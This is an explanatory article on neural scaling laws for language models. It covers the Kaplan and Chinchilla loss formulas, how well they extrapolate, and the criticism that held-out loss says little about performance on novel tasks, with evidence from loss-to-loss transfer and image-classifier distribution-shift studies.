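# What neural scaling laws predict: held-out loss and performance on novel tasks

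## What a scaling law fits and what the criticism says

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of data it learned from, and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (the training compute, counted in FLOP). Researchers obtain the formula by training a range of relatively small networks, recording the error of each, and fitting a curve. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers can usually afford a large training run only once, so they want to know beforehand roughly how it will turn out.

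Forecasters of AI progress use the same curves as evidence of what future models will be able to do. Critics respond that the curves show average prediction error on text like the training text, and that this average is a poor guide to performance on tasks unlike anything in that text. Judging the objection requires knowing what the error is and which text it is averaged over.

### Loss, held-out text and distribution

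During pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model has one task, which is to give a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's score on each token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), one of the founding papers of the field, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would score 10.8 nats on every token.

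The average of these scores over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Some authors report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about seven tokens at each step.

A model could lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so researchers hold some text out of training and measure the loss on that. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of the 22.9 billion tokens in their collection as a test set. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) instead used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss. They could do this because their runs used fewer tokens than the collection contained, so nearly all the text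 was new to the model.

The model has not seen the held-out documents, but they come from the same sources, in the same proportions, as the documents it trained on. The two samples therefore share a distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of a preceding passage and a next token. The loss is an expectation over this distribution. In practice, the distribution depends on what text researchers chose to collect. WebText2, the collection used for the 2020 laws, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts made up to October 2018 with a score of at least 3. MassiveText, which Hoffmann and colleagues used, is 45 per cent pages from a web scrape called MassiveWeb, 30 per cent books, 10 per cent pages from another web scrape, 10 per cent news, 4 per cent computer code from GitHub and 1 per cent Wikipedia.

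A law fitted on MassiveText therefore describes error on that mix of text, and a different mix could change all the constants. Text can lie outside the distribution to different degrees. A legal contract is probably slightly outside it. A puzzle in a notation invented last week is much further outside, and the held-out test set contains nothing like it.

### The power law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture on which nearly all language models rest, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They left out of this count the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trend was cleaner without them. Where data was plentiful and training ran nearly to convergence, one formula fitted the loss on WebText2's test set:

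L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13, whose value depends on the vocabulary and has no fundamental significance. The formula is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the models' losses followed it over about six orders of magnitude. With N fixed, varying depth and width over a wide range changed the loss by only a few per cent.

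The loss follows the power law with impressive regularity, but the exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly as parameters are added. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters. The paper gives similar laws for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for optimally allocated compute (exponent 0.050). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

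Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss falls to zero as models grow. That cannot happen, because even the best reader cannot always predict the next word. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

### The Chinchilla form

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, wrote the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and modelled the final loss as a sum:

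L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of this distribution would have, so it estimates the randomness of the text itself. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained transformer of size N falls short of the ideal predictor. The last term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers call the full formula the Chinchilla form, after the model that the team built with its help.

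To find the five constants, the team searched for the values that brought the formula closest to the recorded losses. They compared logarithms, so that a miss counted in proportion to the loss. They scored each miss with the Huber function, which squares small misses but lets large ones grow only linearly, so that a few odd runs have limited influence on the curve. The search started from a grid of different guesses, and they kept the best result:

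E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a larger model means less text, and the formula gives the point where the total loss is lowest. The 2020 paper had found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73; the 2022 paper put the exponent near 0.5. For ten times the compute, the 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large, while the 2022 paper recommended one about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which training steps shrink over a run, which the earlier team had not matched to the length of each run. They tested their recommendation with Chinchilla,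 a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and did better on a large range of tasks.

The team also repeated part of the analysis with models trained only on web text and models trained only on GitHub code, and found much the same best split between model size and data. This is evidence that laws of similar shape recur across distributions. It doesn't show how a model trained on web text does on code, since in each case the team fitted the law and measured the loss on the same kind of text.

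### A worked example

For Chinchilla itself, N = 70 billion, so the size penalty is 406.4 divided by N^0.34, or 0.083. D = 1.4 trillion, so the data penalty is 410.7 divided by D^0.28, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token.

If the model has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the text, which takes 100 times the compute, the penalties shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss is 1.81. The reducible loss halves, while the total loss falls by 0.12 nats, or 6 per cent. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to about 1.75.

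The formula gives no way to judge whether a fall in held-out loss from 1.94 to 1.81 is large. It has no term for arithmetic, translation or chess, and a reader who had never used a language model could not guess from the two losses what the better model can do that the other cannot.

The split between reducible and irreducible loss is an estimate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the 2022 fit were ambiguous, with readings that differed by as much as 15.2 per cent, but that the choice among them hardly changed the constants. They then deliberately distorted the counts. When they added the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracted the same number, the estimate of E, the irreducible loss, ranged from 1.565 to 1.897. This range is not an error bar on the original value,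 because the distortions were deliberate and the exponent for model size shifted along with E. Still, 1.897 is higher than the loss of 1.81 nats that the original constants give for the larger model above. Data from one range of model sizes can leave the irreducible loss fairly uncertain, and its value matters more the further one extrapolates.

### How a skill can vanish in an average

Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a particular skill, such as carrying a digit in a long addition, and that a model lacks it. If learning the skill would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 3 nats, the model would give the right token about 20 times its former probability, for example 80 per cent instead of 4. That is a large improvement on those tokens, but it would lower the average loss by only 3 divided by 100,000, or 0.00003 nats.

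A gain this small would not show up on a loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, which is several hundred times the size of the gain. The 0.12 nats in the worked example could consist of about 4,000 such gains, and we can't tell from the total which skills contributed to it.

The skill in the example is not rare in absolute terms, since 14 million tokens in a training set of 1.4 trillion would require it. WebText2's test set would hold about 6,600 such tokens, enough to measure the skill separately if someone picked them out. A kind of problem that is absent from the test set has zero weight, so the held-out loss would be the same whether or not the model could solve it.

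A model can learn a skill without visibly changing the loss curve, or never learn it even as the loss keeps falling smoothly. The example only separates two easily confused questions, how low the average loss goes and what the model can do at that loss. It gives no reason for pessimism about what larger models will do.

### How well the laws predict loss itself

Even on held-out text from the training distribution, a scaling law is useful only if it predicts runs it was not fitted to. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested this on the original Chinchilla runs. The Chinchilla form described the losses well when it was fitted to all the runs, including those that used the most compute. It did noticeably worse when it was fitted only to low-compute runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times the compute. On a new set of models with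 up to 2 billion parameters, its predictions remained accurate up to about 20 times the compute of the fitted runs but were much worse by 100 times. Li and Maddison's alternative, which treats training as a noisy descent on a simple curved surface and accounts for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates), stayed accurate over much larger increases in compute.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that one reason is the way the Chinchilla form adds its two penalties, which implies that more data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In a grid of training runs, increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than their separate effects combined. The Chinchilla form was accurate in the middle of the grid but inaccurate towards the corners, where models are very large or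 very small for their data. The study's remedy is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*, one extra constant, before adding E.

The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the loss. For Videau and colleagues, the two figures in a cell come from two separate collections of runs, and "far outside" means larger models and more data than any run used in the fit. For Li and Maddison, the percentages are converted from the Huber scores they report.

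| Study | Runs used for the fit | Runs predicted | Chinchilla form | Newer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues | full grid | inside the grid | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Videau and colleagues | full grid | far outside | 2.5 and 5.2 | 2.3 and 0.7 |
| Videau and colleagues | cheap edges of the grid | far outside | 9.8 and 14.6 | 1.5 and 1.2 |
| Li and Maddison | low compute | up to 64 times the compute | about 6 | about 3 |
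| Li and Maddison | low compute | up to 1,024 times the compute | about 9 | about 3 |

The far-outside sets are small, seven runs in one collection and three in the other, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Stating a scaling law's error as a percentage of total loss makes the law look more accurate than it is, because most of that loss is irreducible and no law is needed to predict that it will remain. On a predicted loss of 1.81 nats, a 5 per cent error is 0.09 nats, about three quarters of the gain that the worked example attributes to 100 times the compute. Measuring the error against the reducible loss alone would be a harder test.

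Some extrapolations do much better. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models that learn from particle-physics data, fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP and tested it on five later runs with up to 113 times that compute. All five landed within 1 per cent of the prediction, and the average miss was 0.26 per cent. For every combination of model size and budget in the fit, the researchers had tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the best run, which may account for part of the accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly finds that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws for language models appear even at a few million parameters, though it advises extrapolating them with care. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) was less accurate. It fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted models of 60 to 600 million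 with a typical miss of about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the runs in the fit.

Bends in the curve are a recurring problem for extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest, and left the matter for later work. Adding more power-law terms does not easily solve this. Zhao and Ren (2026) explain in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that the terms look nearly alike over a narrow range of small runs, so ordinary noise leads to large errors when the fit is extended far beyond that range. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compared extrapolation methods and found that the Chinchilla form predicted loss better than a plain power law, but that this advantage did not carry over to predicting the best model size, because quite different constants can fit the same losses.

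Scaling laws predict held-out loss well near the scale of the training runs used to fit them. At 100 times the compute, their reliability depends on the form of the equation and the quality of those runs. The criticism would apply even if their loss predictions were perfect.

### The criticism, in three claims

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated this criticism clearly in 2024, in response to the view that the trends so far will continue for many more orders of magnitude and may lead to artificial general intelligence. They argued that scaling laws show only that perplexity falls, which means that models get better at predicting the next word. Users care much more about what a model can do, and the appearance of new abilities with scale, called emergence, follows no known law. Larger models had brought new abilities until then, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no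 regularity that justified confidence that this would continue.

The underlying question was whether language models can handle only the kinds of task that their training data contains. If so, adding data stops helping once it brings no new kinds of task. Narayanan and Kapoor called the evidence incomplete and accepted that reasonable people could interpret it differently. They leaned towards the sceptical view, partly because the models of the time tended to do poorly on tests built from unseen tasks. They also granted that abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly with scale, but they thought such measures were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

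The argument bundles together three claims, and a person can accept one without the others.

One criticism is that the laws describe average loss on the training distribution and carry no information about loss elsewhere. The first half is true of the formulas above by construction, but the second half has to be tested. Loss on unfamiliar text might fall along with loss on familiar text, in which case the narrowness of the test set would matter little. Kaplan and colleagues already recorded losses on several other collections of text. A relation between the two losses that holds across many kinds of data would count against the criticism, while one that shifts with the data, or breaks down when the new data is different enough, would support it.

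The criticism also concerns performance on tasks. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not determine how a model scores on a benchmark, especially on a kind of problem absent from its training, because loss and score are different quantities. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and one with probability 0.9 succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The score triples, although the loss differs by 0.12 nats per token, the same small step as in the worked example.

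Researchers disagree about how regular the link between loss and task performance is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, say it is unclear whether to expect loss to predict task scores at all, since some studies find clean trends and others find scores that jump or get worse with scale. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) also describes a remaining gap between validation loss and task performance. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that models with quite different training histories fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted task performance against loss. Testing whether loss predicts task performance requires predictions made before the large model exists, on tasks whose distance from the training data is at least roughly known.

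The critics' last claim is about forecasts that go from future compute to future loss, and from future loss to what a machine will be able to do. The measured relation covers only the first step. According to the critics, such forecasts present their conclusions about ability as if they were as precise as the loss curve, even though the curve does not support those conclusions. How much this weakens a particular forecast depends on how it gets from loss to ability, and on whether its author states the uncertainty of that step. Some forecasts skip loss and extend a trend in task results, so the complaint about perplexity does not apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection, that a trend line does not show when it is about to flatten, does apply. They pointed to the clock speeds of computer processors, which rose for years until manufacturers stopped competing on them in the 2000s.

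## Loss on other kinds of text

A low loss on one kind of text can guarantee a low loss on another, so the critics are wrong that a scaling law never gives information about a model's error outside its training distribution. But the guarantee depends on strong conditions, and it doesn't hold for the kind of novelty the critics have in mind. When those conditions aren't met, only experiments can show how loss behaves.

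### What a low loss guarantees

Call the passage before the next token the context, *c*. At each context the model's expected loss has two parts. One is the irreducible part, which even an ideal predictor would have there. The other is a surplus, r(c), which the model adds because its probabilities differ from the true ones. The surplus is never negative, because no set of predictions does better on average than the true probabilities. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

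If P(c) is the share of *c* among all the contexts in the training distribution, the reducible loss is the average surplus:

R_train = Σ P(c) × r(c)

Now take a new kind of text, in which the shares are Q(c). Suppose that the right continuations stay the same, so that each context has the same surplus as before. Suppose also that no context is more than W times as common in the new text as in the training text. Then Q(c) is at most W × P(c), and

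R_new = Σ Q(c) × r(c) ≤ W × Σ P(c) × r(c) = W × R_train

Chinchilla's reducible loss in the earlier worked example was about 0.25 nats per token. With a W of 2, its reducible loss on the new text is at most 0.5 nats. The model would reach that limit only if all of its reducible loss came from half of the training text and the new text consisted only of that half. With a W of 1,000, the limit is 250 nats, which is too loose to be useful, since guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary gives a loss of only 10.8 nats.

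Large values of W arise easily. Code from GitHub makes up 4 per cent of MassiveText, the dataset used to derive the Chinchilla law. In a test set made entirely of this code, each context is up to 25 times as common as in training (provided the context makes clear that it is code), and the limit is about 6 nats. For Wikipedia, which is 1 per cent of the mix, the limit is about 25 nats. Real models do far better than this on both because their errors are not concentrated in code or in Wikipedia, though the average loss alone doesn't rule out such a concentration.

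The bound gives no information about a context that never occurs in the training distribution, such as a puzzle in a newly invented notation, because P(c) is zero and no value of W is large enough.

The other condition can fail too. The words "the prime minister is" are followed by different names in newspapers from different decades. A model that had learned the older newspapers perfectly would do badly on the newer ones, and more training on the older ones would not help.

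### Parallel curves on books and Wikipedia

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2, then measured the loss on two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. As the models grew, the loss on all four fell along a power law with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. It was higher than the loss on WebText2 by a roughly constant number of nats, though the plot's caption describes the gap as small but very slowly growing, which means that loss on the other text fell slightly less than loss on WebText2.

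They also found that a model's loss on other text seemed to depend almost entirely on its loss on WebText2. They compared one large model throughout its training with smaller models that had finished theirs. When the large model had the same loss on WebText2 as a small one, the two also had about the same loss on the other text. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the number of layers made no difference either, apart from one 12-layer model that overfitted one of the book collections.

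This counts against the strong form of the criticism. Someone who knew only the WebText2 curve and one small model's loss on Wikipedia could have made a good guess at the Wikipedia loss of a model many times larger. However, the texts differed only modestly. WebText2 is a web scrape, and Wikipedia and books are mostly ordinary prose, so WebText2 contains most of the vocabulary and grammar they use.

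### A formula that links two losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, tried texts that differ much more. They trained 88 models on each of six collections, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the collections were general web text, one consisted largely of mathematics and scientific writing, and one, StarCoder, was entirely computer code. The relation between a model's loss on its own training distribution and its loss on another followed what they call a shifted power law:

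L_new ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_new

The expression in brackets is the reducible loss on the training distribution. E_new is the loss a model would still have on the new text if it had learned the training distribution perfectly. The researchers estimated E_new by measuring the loss of all 88 models on the new text, fitting an ordinary scaling law to the results, and taking the loss at which that law levels off. They then had only K and κ left to fit.

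The exponent κ describes how reductions in loss on text similar to the training data carry over to other text. At κ = 1 the relation is a straight line, and each nat of reduction on the similar text lowers loss on the other text by K nats. If κ is above 1, the returns diminish, so the last reductions on the similar text do little for the other text. If κ is below 1, the returns increase as loss falls.

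The table applies the formula, with the study's reported constants, to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. The new text is the correct answer to a test question, and L_new is the model's loss on that answer given the question. In HellaSwag, each question is a short description of an everyday scene, and the correct answer is its sensible ending. MMLU-STEM consists of exam questions in science and mathematics, and ARC-Easy consists of easier school science questions.

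| Reducible loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag (κ = 1.08) | MMLU-STEM (κ = 0.53) | ARC-Easy (κ = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
| 0.50 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
| 0 (the floor) | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.07 |

HellaSwag loss falls almost in step with the training loss. On ARC-Easy, the first half-nat drop in training loss lowers the loss by about 1 nat, and the next quarter-nat lowers it by another 0.8, so the improvement per nat of training loss rises by more than half. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that questions like these may belong to a rare part of the training text, which models learn only when they are large or late in training. If so, this is the vanishing skill from the previous section, measured here on the tokens that depend on it.

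To test the formula beyond the runs used to fit it, the team trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, using about 20 times the compute of the largest of those runs. The curves generally extended well to these larger models. In the table, a reducible loss of 0.5 is roughly what the study's own law predicts for the best models in the fit, and 0.25 is roughly what it predicts for the larger models. The bottom row extrapolates far beyond both. The floor of 0.07 for ARC-Easy is not a realistic forecast, because it would mean near certainty about every token of every answer. The researchers find the floors the hardest quantity to estimate and consider them the most likely reason the curves would fail if extrapolated further.

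The predictions were better for some tests than for others. In one exercise the team forecast the test losses of a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on a new collection, using eight small runs on that collection and a few runs on FineWeb-Edu. The best method for each test missed the loss by an average of 1.2 per cent on HellaSwag and 10.2 per cent on ARC-Easy. On a loss near 3 nats, the ARC-Easy error is about 0.3 nats, more than a third of the gain between the second and third rows of the table. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the eight runs alone missed by 2.1 and 16.8 per cent, so including the FineWeb-Edu runs helped, though not enormously.

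For models trained on web text with little or no code, the loss on StarCoder fell as the loss on web text fell, but with clearly diminishing returns, and getting better at predicting English eventually stopped helping much with code. Even where the training and test collections looked alike, the lowest projected loss for a model trained on one and tested on the other was often well above what training directly on the second could reach. Adding the missing kind of text to the training data closes such a gap, but increasing scale does not.

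So the relation between losses still holds, in a weaker form, when the texts differ much more than web pages and Wikipedia do. The constant offset found in 2020 is a special case, a good approximation when the texts are similar. StarCoder contains English comments and web pages contain some code, so even this test did not use a kind of text wholly absent from training.

### The training data sets the curve

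In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested what moves such a curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. For a given training setup, they plotted a curve of the checkpoints' loss on one collection of text against their loss on another. They then changed one part of the setup, trained again from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. The design came from work on image classifiers, whose accuracy on familiar pictures is often closely linked to their accuracy on shifted ones.

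Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, moved it moderately. Even two nearly identical tokenizers gave visibly different curves because they mark the start and end of a text differently. Other changes had little effect. Models with different sizes, context lengths, learning rates and training schedules lay on the same curve, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text quite differently, shifted it only slightly.

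Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with at most 420 million parameters and added published models to the comparison. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but the models they trained are too small to confirm this.

This result partly answers the criticism and partly supports it. If the curve relating home loss to loss on other text doesn't depend on model size, a forecaster can measure it on small models and use it for large ones. But each mix of training data has its own curve, and developers change the mix from one generation of models to the next. A forecaster who treats the curve as fixed over the long term is assuming that the data will stay much the same, or that someone will measure the curve again.

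In one of the study's examples, a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of the same school science questions. Its loss on the correct answers still fell along a shifted power law, as smoothly as on tests where it did well. The same happened on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions.

The two facts are compatible because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent and the most probable wrong answer 3 per cent, and after more training it gives them 2 and 6 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, a large improvement, but the model still picks the wrong answer. It may have learned what an answer to a science question sounds like without learning which answer is true.

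Mayilvahanan and colleagues reasonably take the example as evidence that loss is useful, since it can show progress that accuracy misses. But a critic can cite the same model as a case where loss on the task itself, a far closer measure than loss on web text, fell predictably while accuracy did not rise above chance. Whether further training would have raised it above chance depends on how loss maps to accuracy.

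### When the data mix changes

If each data mix has its own curve, changing the mix halfway through training should change how the ordinary validation loss relates to benchmark scores. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SuperValid*, a study from Ant Group. They trained a model on 2 trillion tokens in two equal stages and recorded its losses every 25 billion tokens. For the second stage, they raised the proportion of synthetic text (text written by other language models). The loss on held-out text jumped at the switch, and the curve linking that loss to the model's benchmark scores was replaced by a different one, with a wide gap between the two.

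A second experiment compared three models with different architectures and data mixes. Again, no single curve related ordinary validation loss to benchmark scores across all three. Weighting some tokens more than others, as *Capability Salience Vector* proposes, did not produce such a curve either.

The study addresses this problem by measuring loss on different text. It starts from the questions in 16 benchmarks, grouped into six fields such as knowledge, basic mathematics and code generation. A language model extracts the concepts and reasoning patterns each question requires. A search tool looks for passages about them in FineWeb, a large web collection, and a second model discards the irrelevant ones. Finally, a language model rewrites the rest into longer passages with explanations, new questions and worked solutions. Sun and colleagues call the loss on the resulting 86,102 samples SuperValid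 loss.

This loss did much better, and its relation to the scores did not break when the data mix changed. Across published models from several developers, an S-shaped curve relating SuperValid loss to the average score in each field fitted with a typical error of about 4 points on a 100-point scale. These errors measure how closely a fitted curve matches the scores, which is an easier test than forecasting a model left out of the fit. The study also acknowledges that each model used its own tokenizer, which weakens the comparison across developers because loss per token means something slightly different when tokens are longer or shorter.

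Sun and colleagues describe their validation text as out-of-distribution, which is reasonable if they mean that it does not come from the model's training mix. The description is much harder to accept in relation to the tests, because the team distilled the text from the same benchmarks whose scores it is supposed to track, and the samples contain questions and solutions on the same concepts. The team concedes that its method is "benchmark-informed rather than fully benchmark-independent". The text would be better described as outside the training distribution and near the test distribution.

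There is some evidence that the rewritten text not only copies the test but also captures something about the subject that the test's wording does not. For the knowledge field, the team also tried using the benchmark questions themselves, with the right answers filled in, as validation text. The error was about 8.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the full method. With the raw FineWeb passages, before rewriting, it was 4.8.

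This method doesn't help with a task that nobody has thought of yet, because developers need its questions to build the text. But it does show that the problem is more the choice of text to average over than loss itself as a measure. A developer who knows which subject matters can choose better text and get a steadier signal.

### Carrying a law to a new domain

A related question is whether a scaling law fitted in one domain can replace one for another domain where text is scarce or training is too expensive. This question concerns new models trained on the second domain, rather than web-trained models tested on unfamiliar text. Earlier work on scaling laws for transfer studied a different case, in which models train first on one kind of text and then continue on another.

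Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different collections, and found that a shifted power law also links their training losses. Researchers can therefore translate a scaling law from one collection to another instead of fitting a new one. With a full set of runs on one collection and eight on another, the translated law accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in loss among all 88 models on the second collection. A law fitted to the eight runs alone accounted for 45 to 98 per cent, depending on the collection.

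Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, try to manage with no training runs in the new domain at all. They treat the change of domain as a loss of information. A quantity ρ stands for the share of the information useful for prediction that survives the change, from 1 (all of it) down towards 0. Re-encoding the text without losing anything, for example by renumbering the tokens, leaves ρ at 1, and they argue that the exponents and the floor of the scaling law then stay the same. When information is lost, the Chinchilla form changes in two places:

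L = E + A/N^α + (B/D^β) × ρ^(−ν) + g × (1 − ρ)^μ

The factor ρ^(−ν) makes the data penalty larger, because the model learns less from each token. The last term raises the loss floor, because no amount of data can recover the missing information. The constants ν, g and μ come from experiments on deliberately degraded text from the original domain, and only ρ has to come from the new domain.

Han and colleagues' hardest test went from OpenWebText, a general web collection, to hospital discharge summaries. They treated the summaries as a restricted version of ordinary English, with a smaller vocabulary and many stock phrases. They estimated ρ at 0.54 from how much more a standard file-compression program shrank the summaries than it shrank web text. Using only this ρ and the OpenWebText scaling law, they predicted a data exponent of 0.321, close to the 0.325 measured by training models on the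 summaries.

The predicted floor was less accurate. Han and colleagues predicted 4.00 nats and found 4.41. Two rival formulas, in which the floor can hardly change, did worse, predicting about 3.4 and 3.5. But an error of 0.41 nats is still more than three times the reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute in the Chinchilla example, so the prediction is more useful for judging how fast the loss will fall than where it will end up.

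The study's summary gives a maximum error of 3 per cent for the exponents, but some errors in its second set of tests were larger. In those tests, the team added noise to hospital measurements and predicted how models that forecast deaths would scale. The predicted exponents were off by 2.9 to 5.5 per cent, and at the mildest noise level one of the rival formulas was more accurate.

The approach depends on the new domain containing less information than the old one, and nothing the old one lacks. Han and colleagues warn that their estimate of ρ may fail when the new text does contain such information, and that the constants may be unreliable between unrelated domains such as ordinary prose and computer code. A problem of a kind absent from the training text is new information in this sense, so the method is least useful for the novel problems that critics doubt most.

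## Image and materials models tested on shifted data

Image classification allows the most direct comparison of performance on familiar and shifted data. A new set of photographs can use the same categories as the old one, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the two. The main studies date from 2019 to 2024, and their accuracy figures apply to models from those years. The relationship between the two accuracies is more relevant to the criticism than the level of either.

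### A second ImageNet test set

ImageNet contains photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Models train on about 1.2 million labelled examples, and for years researchers compared them on one fixed test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the source of much of ImageNet. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. The team then sampled ten images per class so that workers had selected the new images about as often as the old ones.

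Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, went from 56.5 to 44.0. Chance could not explain this, since sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspect was the years that researchers had spent tuning models against the same test set. In that case later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old, but they gained slightly more:

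new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, though they could not rule out a tuning effect that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

They had good evidence that small choices in building a test set affect scores. From the same candidates they assembled two more test sets, using images that workers had selected more often. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test when the average selection rate was 93 per cent, 3.2 points lower when it was 85 per cent, and 11.8 points lower when it was 73 per cent, the rate in the main replication. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from one website. The 14-point spread was about as wide as the range of scores among nearly all the convolutional networks (the standard image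 models of the time) that came after AlexNet.

So accuracy on held-out images did not carry over even to a faithful copy of the test, but improvements in it did.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Accuracy on the original test again predicted accuracy well on test sets of unaltered photographs from new sources. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, on several kinds of image. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, for some of their tests.

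| Training images | Shifted test images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the replicated test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | the same classes, with photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| wildlife photographs from fixed cameras | photographs from other cameras | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for the rest |
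| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random (Gaussian) noise added | 0.44 |
| tissue samples from some hospitals | samples from a new hospital | no clear line |

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise, as an illustration rather than an established explanation. Give every image a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give every classifier a single skill level s. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all the images gives

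accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, which applies the inverse of Φ, accuracy on any test set is a linear function of skill s, so plotting accuracy on one test set against accuracy on another also gives a straight line. For example, if two test sets have σ = 1 and mean difficulties of 0 and 0.5, a classifier with skill 1 scores 76 per cent on the easier set and 64 per cent on the harder one, while a classifier with skill 2 scores 92 and 86 per cent. The gap narrows as skill rises, much as it did on ImageNet.

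The model includes only one kind of skill. A line appears if the shifted images require more of the skill that the familiar images test, but there is no reason to expect one if they require a different skill.

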